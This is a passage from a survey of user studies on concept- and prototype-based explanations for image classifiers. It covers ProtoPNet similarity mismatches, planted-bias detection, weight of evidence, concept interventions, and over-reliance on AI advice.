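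Davoodi and colleagues also suggest that the mismatch arises because a classifier only needs a photograph to be closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones, not close to any of them. They trained a TesNet with only one prototype for each of seven animal classes, and it was about 88% accurate even though the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. If a photograph's squared distance is 0.5 from the fox prototype and 0.9 from the wolf prototype, ProtoPNet's formula gives scores of about 1.1 and 0.7, so the network classifies the photograph as a fox even though the match is poor.

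### Nearest neighbours

Similarity can also serve as a post-hoc explanation of an ordinary classifier. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) studied a classifier that sorted photographs into baseball and everything else, mostly other sports. They asked 149 people to predict its answers for 60 photographs, in three blocks of 20, and told them the actual answer after each one. In the last two blocks, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours, the pictures that the network represented most similarly.

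In the final block, participants shown neighbours predicted 14.3 of 20 answers correctly on average, compared with 12.8 in the control group, a highly significant difference. However, the researchers had chosen the photographs so that the classifier was right on 14 of every 20. A participant who always expected the classifier to be right would have scored 14, so participants shown neighbours did only slightly better than this simple strategy.

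Seeing neighbours helped participants most when the neighbours belonged to the class that the classifier chose. When few neighbours belonged to that class, participants did worse than the control group. This suggests that people chose the most common class among the neighbours, which works only if the classifier tends to choose that class too.

The classifier applied a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to 4,096 numbers describing each photograph. The researchers found neighbours by reducing these numbers to a two-dimensional map and measuring distances there. The classifier never used those distances, so there was no guarantee that the neighbours reflected how it made its decisions. ProtoPNet, by contrast, computes its output from the similarities it shows.

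The neighbours also affected how people saw the photographs. Participants said whether each picture was really about baseball, and the control group was right about 98% of the time. In the group shown neighbours, accuracy fell from 98.9% before seeing them to 92.4% and 93.4% afterwards. For one photograph, 56% of this group gave the right answer, against 99% of the control group. Some may have confused the question about the picture with the question about the classifier. The researchers had also deliberately picked photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. Still, the finding matters for anyone measuring whether people and networks agree, since an explanation could raise agreement by misleading people.

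### Have newer methods closed the gap?

In their survey, Elhadri and colleagues describe the gap between computed and human similarity as unresolved. They reproduce an example in which ProtoTree gave scores from 0.960 to 0.993 to matches that may look quite different to people. LucidPPN, one of the newer networks they cover, separates out the role of colour but not the roles of shape and texture.

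*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) instead changes the prototypes to suit the user. Its algorithm finds prototypes that respond to several dissimilar things and splits them. This could help users see what a prototype stands for, but a prototype with a clear meaning can still produce puzzling matches, as TesNet's do.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test. Its method assigns every patch of an image to one of 1,024 concepts, with at most 16 concepts per image. In the study, 120 people saw a prototype and four regions of a new image, and chose the region they thought the prototype corresponded to. They chose the right region 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net (a prototype network from 2023) and 53% for CFM, where guessing would give 25%. Participants also rated DisParQ's prototypes as the most consistent.

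This is progress on finding the right part of an object, though people still missed almost a third of the matches. The 69% isn't comparable with TesNet's 43%, because picking the best of four regions is easier than deciding whether two patches show the same thing. For example, people can easily match a wheel among windows and doors to a wheel prototype, even if the two wheels look very different.

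Matching parts also leaves out some of what DisParQ uses. The method stores how a part looks, such as the type of wheel, in a separate code. Removing these codes lowers classification accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, but the study didn't test whether people understand them.

Telling similar classes apart often depends on details. In *ProDG* (2026), which generates prototype images for existing classifiers, participants chose which of several explanations matched a photograph. They did significantly better than chance on ImageNet, whose classes are mostly easy to tell apart, but less well on bird species.

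The newest methods therefore seem to have narrowed the gap between where people see a match and where networks compute one. None of these studies repeated HIVE's comparison of people's ratings of how similar two patches are with the network's scores, so it is unknown whether the ratings and scores now agree.

### A correct score that misleads

ProtoPNet's scores are faithful in the narrow sense that the network computes them and uses them to calculate the logit, as it did with the 3.954 for the sparrow's head. But the explanation also shows two pictures, and the reader has to infer why they match. In the compression experiment, a reader would have attributed the score to the head's shape or markings, even though it depended heavily on the compression.

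The explanation is therefore misleading about what causes the score, even though it describes the score itself accurately. The score is caused by the layers that turn a patch into numbers, and these are as hard to interpret as the layers of any other network.

Mistakes of this kind are easiest to catch when people know the subject. As Hoffmann and colleagues point out, anyone can see that a bird's head doesn't belong on its stomach, but a bad match between two medical scans may look reasonable. Doctors might also reject a good match because the scans look different to them, when the network has matched the scans on a real sign of disease that doctors haven't learned to see.

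## Can people work out which evidence the network weighs most?

People may understand every concept in an explanation, such as "wheel" and "yellow" for the school bus, and still not know which ones matter most to the output. Some researchers test this by asking people which features affect the network's output. Others show people concepts with their weights and ask them to predict the output.

Researchers can judge whether people have correctly identified which features matter only if they know what the network uses, and with ordinary photographs they seldom do. They can solve this by planting a bias in the training data. For example, they can make images in which colour is related to the class, train a network on them, and check that it has learned to use colour.

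### Two invented animals

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, ran an experiment of this kind. They generated pictures of two animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. One pair of legs sits further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. In a narrow range between the two, the legs could belong to either animal. In that range, the researchers made Stretchies redder and Peekies bluer, so colour could help the network tell them apart. Outside that range, they gave Peekies mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly round ones, although the legs already identified the animal. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

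To find out what the trained network used, they changed one attribute at a time and recorded the effect on the output.

| Attribute changed | Predicted class flipped | Median change in logit | Variation explained by a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
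| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

They counted legs, colour and block shape as relevant, and posture and background as irrelevant. Bending the animal changed the logit about as much as reshaping its blocks, so shape and posture differ less than these labels suggest. But of the two, only reshaping tended to push the logit in a predictable direction.

The 240 participants came from Prolific and had academic degrees. They watched three short videos, passed comprehension tests, and were split at random into three groups of 80. The baseline group saw 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by logit from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy, with no other explanation. The second group saw counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the logit to rise or fall. The network was invertible, so the researchers could compute these images exactly from altered activations.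 The third group saw five concepts, each with ten example images and highlighted regions. The researchers found these concepts with matrix factorization, adapting the method behind ICE.

Each participant then marked five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among the remaining participants.

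| Attribute | Right answer | Baseline (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the baseline, although they helped people identify the legs and the colour and made them worse at rejecting the background. The counterfactual images changed the background very slightly along with everything else. Of the 21 people who mentioned this change, 12 concluded that the background mattered.

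The concept group did worse than random guessing, which would score 50%. Someone who answered "irrelevant" every time would have scored 40%. More than four-fifths of the group thought the background mattered, and more than half thought the legs did not. The concepts therefore seem to have misled people.

### Why plain examples beat the concepts

The baseline showed pictures in a grid ordered by the network's output, so participants who were asked which attributes go with that output could compare the two ends and see what differed. The concept group's images had no such ordering. Sixt and colleagues considered sorting each concept's images into "more Peeky" and "more Stretchy", but the concepts were too weakly related to the logit. The five most strongly related concepts had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34, so each accounted for about 4% to 12% of the logit's variation. Sorted columns would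 have contained both animals, which might have confused people.

The concept group therefore had less information relevant to the questions. The result shows only that these concepts could not replace the sorted grid. A better test of whether concepts add anything would give everyone the grid and one group the concepts as well.

The highlighting also caused problems. Colour and block shape occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the animal can't show which of them matters. The position of the legs is relative to the spine, so no single region contains it. One participant expected only the legs and nearby blocks to be highlighted if the legs' position mattered. The whole animal was highlighted, and the participant took this as evidence that the position didn't matter. Like ordinary heat maps, the heat maps on the concepts showed which regions mattered but not which properties of those regions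 did.

Participants in all three groups also tended to look for rules without exceptions. Some saw both blue Stretchies and blue Peekies and concluded that colour could not matter, and most of them missed the colour bias. Others noticed that Peekies were more often blue, which is the right way to reason about a network that combines several pieces of uncertain evidence.

Sixt and colleagues designed the images to be hard for existing explanation methods, and predicted before the study that concept-based explanations would do worse than the baseline. They argue that real images pose the same difficulty, since race and gender, for example, overlap in photographs of faces. This is a fair point, but many concepts, such as wheels or watermarks, occupy their own region of an image. The study provides little evidence about those, and it tested only one way of finding concepts, in one unusual network.

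The baseline, looking at the network's predictions, was not very hard to beat, either. In an earlier study by the same team, only 49% of 43 participants identified the colour bias this way. The pilot study in *Two4Two* (2021) used the same kind of images with different biases and had a similar result. 83% of its 30 participants confirmed that the network used the position of the limbs, but only 43% found the colour bias and 47% a bias in the animals' rotation. Since the predictions left about half of participants unaware of a subtle bias, a better explanation could help a great deal.

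### When people know what to look for

Concepts did much better in an experiment reported in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022). The paper's method traces the credit for an output backwards through the network, separately for each unit it treats as a concept. Users see where each important concept appears in the photograph, along with other images in which the same concept mattered most.

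The researchers trained two classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants, who knew about the border, saw explanations for bordered images and judged whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border had an effect | Correct when it had none |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
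| Integrated gradients (a heat-map method) | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in each column. Participants did better with the concepts than with any other explanation in the study, including the other two heat-map methods, but found the concepts the least clear. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, although they did little better than chance.

This task avoided the two main difficulties in Sixt and colleagues' study, because the border had its own region of the image and people had only one possibility to check. Even so, they wrongly blamed the border in 27% of the cases where it had no effect. The experiment also had no group that saw only predictions, so seeing the network's outputs for the same photographs with and without a border might have worked just as well.

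Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much knowing what to look for matters. They asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on a planted artefact, such as a text tag. The researchers told one group about possible artefacts but not the other. The table gives the median ratings for classifiers that relied on an artefact.

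| Explanation | Not told of artefacts | Told of artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only people who saw TCAV scores and knew about the possible artefacts rejected these classifiers. This makes sense, since people wouldn't use TCAV to test for a tag they don't suspect. Adebayo and colleagues also compared networks computationally and found that TCAV scores for ordinary concepts did not reveal which network relied on an artefact. When the artefact was a blurred background, even testing for it directly did not reveal this.

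TCAV thus seems better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one, but the evidence from people is fairly coarse. The informed TCAV group gave normal classifiers a median rating of 3, only one point above the biased ones. People's recommendations also depend on more than whether they notice a bias. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people would approve a model for use even when they knew it was biased.

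One study suggests that people may not object when an AI uses irrelevant evidence, even when this is easy to see. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Beside each photograph, participants saw five concept images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five shared the photograph's background, this suggested that the AI was using the background, which was irrelevant to the danger.

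An instruction video warned participants that concept images which are too similar raise doubts about how well an AI will handle new situations. Participants then rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. The average rating was 60.1 when the concept images all matched the photograph in the person's distance from the tracks, and 48.5 when the distance varied. The average was 55.0 when the background matched and 53.6 when it varied, which was not a significant difference. Only 5 of the 59 participants rated the AI at least five points lower when the background matched, while 14 rated it at least five points higher.

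Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered the easier question of which features matter for danger, ignoring the rest, instead of working out which features the AI used. This is plausible, but the study didn't ask participants which features the AI used. Some may have noticed that it relied on the background but not thought this a fault.

### Combining many concepts

In the second kind of task, people already have the weights and need to combine them. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*. The network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The researchers fitted a regression that predicted the network's output from the objects labelled in each photograph, which gave every concept a weight for each kind of scene.

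Participants saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked the ones they could see. The interface added up the weights of the ticked concepts for four possible scenes and updated the totals with each tick. Participants then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Participants | Concepts present that people recognised | Network's output predicted | Median time per image |
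|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | 25 | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Random guessing among four scenes would be right 25% of the time. The concept groups did slightly better than the group shown examples, but scores varied so much that a gap of five points could easily be due to chance. If the reported standard deviations describe differences between participants, the gap between the group shown 8 concepts and the group shown examples has a standard error of nearly 8 points.

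The accuracy figures for the concept groups don't show whether people could have combined the weights themselves, because the interface did it for them. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated accuracy from the concepts people ticked, taking the scene with the highest total as the prediction. They had also selected photographs for which correct ticks would always give the network's output, so accuracy fell below 100% only because people missed concepts or ticked them wrongly.

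Participants also chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation, after seeing how often explanations of each size matched the network's output. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues propose an upper limit of 32. Many methods exceed this limit, including the bottleneck model for birds, which uses 112 attributes.

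The limit of 32 concepts is based mainly on these preferences and on the longer times. Nobody did the prediction task with more than 32 concepts, and accuracy barely changed between 8 and 32. Recognition had already fallen by more than ten points with 16 concepts. So 32 is a reasonable rule of thumb, but people are not known to stop understanding at that point. The limit applies to concepts that a reader has to check one by one. A network such as FaCT can have thousands of concepts and still show only the few that contributed most to one output.

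### Weights that depend on the photographs

In the same paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that the weights themselves can be unreliable. Methods with predefined concepts need photographs in which people have labelled those concepts, but the network was usually trained on different photographs. The researchers explained the same scene classifier twice, once with labelled photographs from ADE20k and once with those from Pascal.

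The results differed greatly between the two datasets. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. "Dog" was important for "corn field" only with Pascal, where dogs appear in 12% of the photographs, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k.

The problem also affected other methods. NetDissect names a network's units by comparing the regions where they are active with labelled objects. Of 123 units, 60 (69 according to the supplementary material) received very different names from the two collections. One unit was named "pool table" using one collection and "horse" using the other. For TCAV, the two collections produced almost unrelated directions for the same concept, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, even though each direction detected the concept well in its own collection.

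A participant in a user study could therefore learn the weights from one collection perfectly and fail a test based on the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using photographs similar to the network's training data. They acknowledge this is difficult, because few large collections have concept labels.

They also found that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. They trained simple linear detectors for the concepts on features from a standard network and scored them by average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks images with a given concept or class above images without it. After adjusting for how common each concept or class was, the median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. In the bird data, the median was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

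"Bathroom", for instance, scored 43.3%, but the five concepts with the highest weights in its explanation all scored lower. Toilet came closest at 39.9%, and bathtub scored only 11.1%. If the network recognised bathrooms by first recognising bathtubs, one would expect bathtubs to be easier to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn.

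A low score for a concept is a good reason to doubt that its name describes what the network responds to, but it doesn't prove that the network uses nothing related to the concept. For example, a network might respond to white curved surfaces, which are weak evidence for a bathtub but help it recognise a bathroom when combined with other evidence. "Bathtub" would then be an inaccurate name for something the network does use. The comparison between concept scores and scene scores is also uneven, because the network was trained to recognise scenes, while the concepts had only linear detectors.

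### Weight of evidence

Even with reliable weights, people need to know what a figure such as 2.0 means. One proposal is to use weight of evidence, which measures how strongly an observation favours one class over the alternatives. For a concept that is present, it is

weight = ln [ P(concept | class) / P(concept | other classes) ]

where ln is the natural logarithm and P(concept | class) is the probability of seeing the concept in an image of that class. The ratio inside the brackets is called a likelihood ratio.

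Suppose a concept appears in 60% of the images of one class and 15% of the rest. The ratio is 4, so the weight is ln 4, or about 1.39. Calculating a probability also requires the prior odds, which are the odds before seeing the concept. If one image in ten belongs to the class, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Seeing the concept multiplies them by 4, giving odds of 4 to 9. This raises the probability of the class from 10% to 4/13, or about 31%.

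In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

ln(new odds) = ln(prior odds) + weight = −2.20 + 1.39 = −0.81

The absence of the concept is evidence against the class. The concept is missing from 40% of the class and 85% of the rest, so the weight is ln(0.40/0.85), or −0.75, and the probability of the class falls to about 5%.

Weights from several concepts can be added if the concepts are independent within each class. A second concept with a weight of 1.39 would then raise the odds to 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the second concept always appears with the first, it adds no new evidence. In general, each concept's weight depends on which concepts have already been counted, so the order of counting can change it.

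Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, developed weight of evidence into a method for explaining classifiers. They argue that people usually explain why one thing happened instead of another, and that weight of evidence does the same by comparing a class with its alternatives. Their method can also rule out alternatives in stages. In a medical example, it first shows the evidence for viral over bacterial diseases, then the evidence for flu over other viral diseases.

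Many classifiers don't compute the necessary probabilities, so the method fits a second model to their predictions and calculates the weights from that. The weights are then only as faithful as the second model. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues note that the probabilities are hard to estimate for complex data such as images. Concepts that are either present or absent make this easier, and researchers have since used them to build decision aids for images.

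To see how people use the weights, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners as they worked with the method. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, the participants answered questions about a model that assigned news articles to six categories, such as "business" or "entertainment", based on features such as length and sentiment.

Seven of the ten struggled with prior probabilities, which took up a third of their tutorial time on average. Most ended up ignoring the prior probabilities or using them incorrectly. For one article in the study, the features had a total weight of 1.68 in favour of "entertainment", but the logarithm of the prior odds was −1.32, so the sum was 0.36, a probability of only 59%. Someone who looked only at the weight of 1.68 would expect a probability of about 84%.

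Participants nevertheless answered the main questions that involved prior probabilities correctly. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the information indirectly, for example through the class probabilities on the screen. If so, their correct answers don't show that they understood how the weights and the prior odds combine.

Some participants also confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. The sign of a feature's value doesn't determine the sign of its weight. For example, a sentiment score of −0.4, meaning that an article's language is gloomy, could have a positive weight as evidence *for* "world news".

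The tutorial may have added to the difficulty. It gave the logarithm of 2 as 0.30, which is the base-10 value, but its table for interpreting the weights used natural logarithms, where the logarithm of 2 is 0.69. The table also classed weights between 1.15 and 2.3 as "substantial" evidence. The weight of 1.39 in the earlier example falls in that range, yet the class is still more likely to be wrong than right.

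Seven of the ten participants gave accurate answers with the staged explanations, and several liked seeing how the model ruled out each group of categories. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that weight of evidence is easier to use than ordinary importance scores. The participants were professionals with up to 20 years of experience, and those who spent longer on the tutorial tended to give better answers. People without such training would probably find the weights harder to interpret.

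## Do people make better decisions with concept-based explanations?

Studies of decisions compare people's answers with the truth, whereas studies of understanding compare them with what the model does. The two are measured separately because a person can do well on one and badly on the other. Someone who always follows a very accurate model without looking at its explanations will usually decide well but understand nothing about the model. A doctor may learn from an explanation that a model treats a ruler beside a mole as a sign of cancer, and still not know whether the mole is cancerous.

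People can misuse a model's advice by accepting it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). An explanation that only makes a model more convincing will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, so its effect on decisions depends on how often the model is right.

Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with a model's advice. Without explanations, they agree with the model 75% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Explanations raise both rates by 15 points, to 90% and 55%. The table shows how many questions they then answer correctly.

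| | Model right on 80 questions | Model right on 40 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 | 66 |
| With explanations | 81 | 63 |

With the better model, people make better decisions even though the explanations didn't help them judge when to trust it. But they now repeat 11 of its 20 mistakes instead of 8, and a human check is supposed to catch those mistakes. With the worse model, the same increase in agreement makes their decisions worse. A good explanation would make people agree with the model more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong.

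*DermINO* (2025) describes this problem among clinicians who used a dermatology model without concept-based explanations. Most diagnosed more accurately with its help, but their diagnoses also moved closer to its predictions, and they made more mistakes on the cases it got wrong.

### Skin lesions and blackjack

Koh and colleagues showed that a concept bottleneck model becomes more accurate when its wrong concept values are replaced with true ones, but they took the true values from the dataset. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people make the corrections. Participants saw the model's answer and concepts, and could move a slider for each concept and watch the answer change.

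In the first of two studies, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten photographs showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on seven of the ten photographs. The doctors were right 78.3% of the time. Those who saw concepts with heat maps scored 81.7%, and those who saw concepts without heat maps scored 75.0%, but with so few doctors this difference could be due to chance. The study can't show whether concepts helped, because every doctor saw them.

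Seven of the doctors used the sliders. They agreed with the model's first answer on 65.6% of the photographs where they used them, compared with 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that the sliders helped doctors match their trust to the model's 70% accuracy. A simpler explanation is that doctors used the sliders when they already doubted the answer. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy is also weak evidence that doctors trusted the model when it was right. If the model were right on seven of ten photographs, a doctor who agreed with four of its right answers and all three wrong ones would agree 70% of the time but be right on only four photographs.

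The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with a model that suggested moves based on the cards. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. A published strategy guide defined the right move. Each person played one game alone and then 14 with the model.

Furby and colleagues formed eight groups by combining two models with four kinds of explanation. The accurate model chose the right move for 98.9% of test images. The inaccurate one did so for 81.3%, because the researchers had trained it on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens. Participants saw the suggested move alone, the move with concepts, the move with concepts and sliders, or all of these with heat maps. The table gives the average percentage of right moves, with the slider groups split by whether people used the sliders.

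| Explanation | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts and sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Concepts and sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts, sliders and heat maps, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |
| Concepts, sliders and heat maps, sliders not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, people's answers agreed more with the model's but did not become significantly more accurate. This holds for the sliders, whose users chose the right move 84.7% of the time, against 83.3% for everyone else. (The paper's table swaps these two labels, as the group averages show.) But people who saw concepts without sliders did better than people who saw only the suggested move (p = 0.042). That p-value came from a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed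 test would give about 0.08, so the result is weak evidence that concepts helped.

Concepts also raised agreement with the model, from 79.8% to 84.5% for the accurate model and from 70.4% to 73.9% for the inaccurate one. Agreement with the model's first suggestion was almost the same whether or not people used the sliders, at 76.7% on moves where they did and 77.1% on other moves. Agreement on moves with the sliders rises to 86.7% if it includes any answer the model gave after people changed the concepts. By that measure, someone who moved the sliders until the model suggested their own preferred move would count as agreeing with it.

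Furby and colleagues warn that the sliders can make people trust the model too much. With the accurate model, relying on it too little seems to have been the bigger problem, since every group would have scored higher by always following its suggestions. With the inaccurate model, people who used the sliders did better than those who didn't. But only 23 of the 52 people who had sliders used them, and those 23 may have been the more careful players.

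Moving the sliders usually made the model's concepts more accurate but not its answers, except with the inaccurate blackjack model. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes altered the diagnosis, and 29 of the 243 changes in blackjack altered the suggested move. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and the model relied on different concepts. If so, a doctor can correct a concept that matters to doctors but that the model hardly uses.

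### Explaining the concepts with analogies

Concepts are of little use to people who don't know the terms. In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) tried to help lay people with everyday comparisons. Their model classified skin lesions as benign or malignant using concepts such as "streaks" and "dots and globules". An explanation might compare a certain type of streak, which is a definite sign of malignancy, to a beak, which is a definite sign of a bird.

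The 280 participants first judged each of 14 images alone, then saw the model's advice and could change their answer. This design separates people who made a mistake because they followed the model from people who would have made it anyway. The model was right on ten of the images. Participants' average accuracy changed as follows:

| Images | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (10) | 56.0% | 79.9% |
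| Model wrong (4) | 40.0% | 21.8% |
| All 14 | 51.5% | 63.3% |

Advice helped participants overall, but it nearly halved their accuracy on images the model got wrong. Even with advice, participants were less accurate than the model alone, which scored 71.4%.

He and colleagues randomly divided participants into five groups. The first saw only the model's advice. The second also saw a short list of concepts marked as strong or moderate evidence, and the third saw sentences on how each concept relates to the diagnosis. The last two groups saw the same sentences with analogies, which appeared automatically for one group and on request for the other.

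| Explanation | Final accuracy | Switched to the model's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | Kept their answer when it was right and the model's was wrong | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 53% | 32% | 462 s |
| List of concepts | 64% | 49% | 48% | 548 s |
| Sentences | 65% | 70% | 35% | 575 s |
| Sentences with analogies | 62% | 54% | 39% | 574 s |
| Analogies on request | 63% | 58% | 43% | 658 s |

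Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The sentences made people more willing to accept good advice, but adding analogies largely cancelled this effect. Some participants couldn't see what the analogies had to do with skin cancer. Only about a quarter of those who saw the analogies automatically found them helpful, compared with about half of those who saw them on request.

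He and colleagues suggest that the sentences also caused over-reliance, because participants who read them kept only 35% of their correct answers when the model disagreed. But participants who saw no explanation kept even fewer, and the differences between groups on this measure were not significant. The evidence is clearer that all four groups with explanations took longer and reported more mental effort than the group without. None of the four was reliably more accurate.

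Most participants still rated the explanations as helpful. These participants trusted the model more, but their ratings were unrelated to how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

### Evidence for every answer

All these explanations support a recommendation that the model has already made. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed dropping the recommendation and showing people evidence for and against each possible answer. In one example, a doctor considering basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, sees that a lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. The doctor can then look at the evidence for other diagnoses before deciding.

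*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea using weight of evidence. The 302 participants judged whether a house's price was low, medium or high. The evidence came from six facts about the house, such as its age and location. These were inputs to a simple statistical model, not concepts found inside a network, so the experiment tests a way of presenting evidence that could also work with concepts.

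One group saw the model's recommendation with the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the recommendation, so they did not know which price the evidence was about. The third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no recommendation. Each person judged 12 houses, and the model was wrong about half of them.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong (over-reliance) | Disagreed when it was right (under-reliance) | Brier score |
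|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
| Evidence for one unnamed price | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

People who saw evidence for all three prices were much less likely to make the same mistakes as the model than people who saw a recommendation, though they also rejected more of its correct answers. They were still better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, agreeing with it 22 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The difference was 8 points in the recommendation group and 5 in the group that saw evidence for one unnamed price. People who saw evidence for all three prices also took no longer to decide.

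Le and colleagues measured decision quality with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence in an answer (from 0 to 1) and whether it was right (1) or wrong (0). A lower score is better. The group with evidence for all three prices scored significantly better than either of the other groups. But all three scores are poor, since someone who reported 50% confidence in every answer would score 0.25.

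The benefit also depends on how often the model is wrong. Half of the model's answers were wrong in this experiment, and over-reliance and under-reliance together caused errors on at least 46% of houses in the recommendation group and 39% in the group with evidence for all prices. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, the figures would be 23% and 27%, so the recommendation group would do better. People might well behave differently with a more accurate model, but the experiment can't show that withholding such a model's recommendations is the right choice.

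In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 new participants to explain each answer in writing. Those who saw evidence about all three prices mentioned the evidence most, and some noticed when it was evenly balanced between two prices. But misleading evidence led them to wrong answers. For one house, all the evidence about "medium" supported it, and there was strong evidence against "high". Everyone in this group chose "medium", but the price was high.

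In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) have since built a version for skin lesions that does use concepts from an image network. A doctor can choose one of seven diagnoses and see which concepts in the photograph count for and against it. They tested how accurately the underlying models classify lesions, but not whether the tool improves anyone's diagnoses.

### How much explanations add to advice

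A single experiment of this size can easily miss a small benefit or find one by chance. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study measured how often people classified something correctly and assigned different people to different kinds of support.

Haag expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people given AI advice alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). In the analogy study, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. With that spread, the first effect would be nearly six points and the second about one, so most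 of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The gain over AI advice alone was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. But compared with decisions made without any help, the effect was larger in the low-risk studies.

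The meta-analysis covered explanations based on important input features, similar examples and counterfactuals, and found no significant difference between them. It had no separate category for concept-based explanations. The average effect was near zero, but results varied between studies more than chance would explain, so explanations may help in some settings and do harm in others.

### New trials with concepts

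*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, 2026), the largest direct test of concept-based explanations, reports more encouraging results from two studies with 705 participants and 6,959 decisions. Participants were more accurate with concept bottleneck models, especially ones whose concepts they could change, than they were alone or with an AI that gave no explanation. But this happened only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and actively used the controls.

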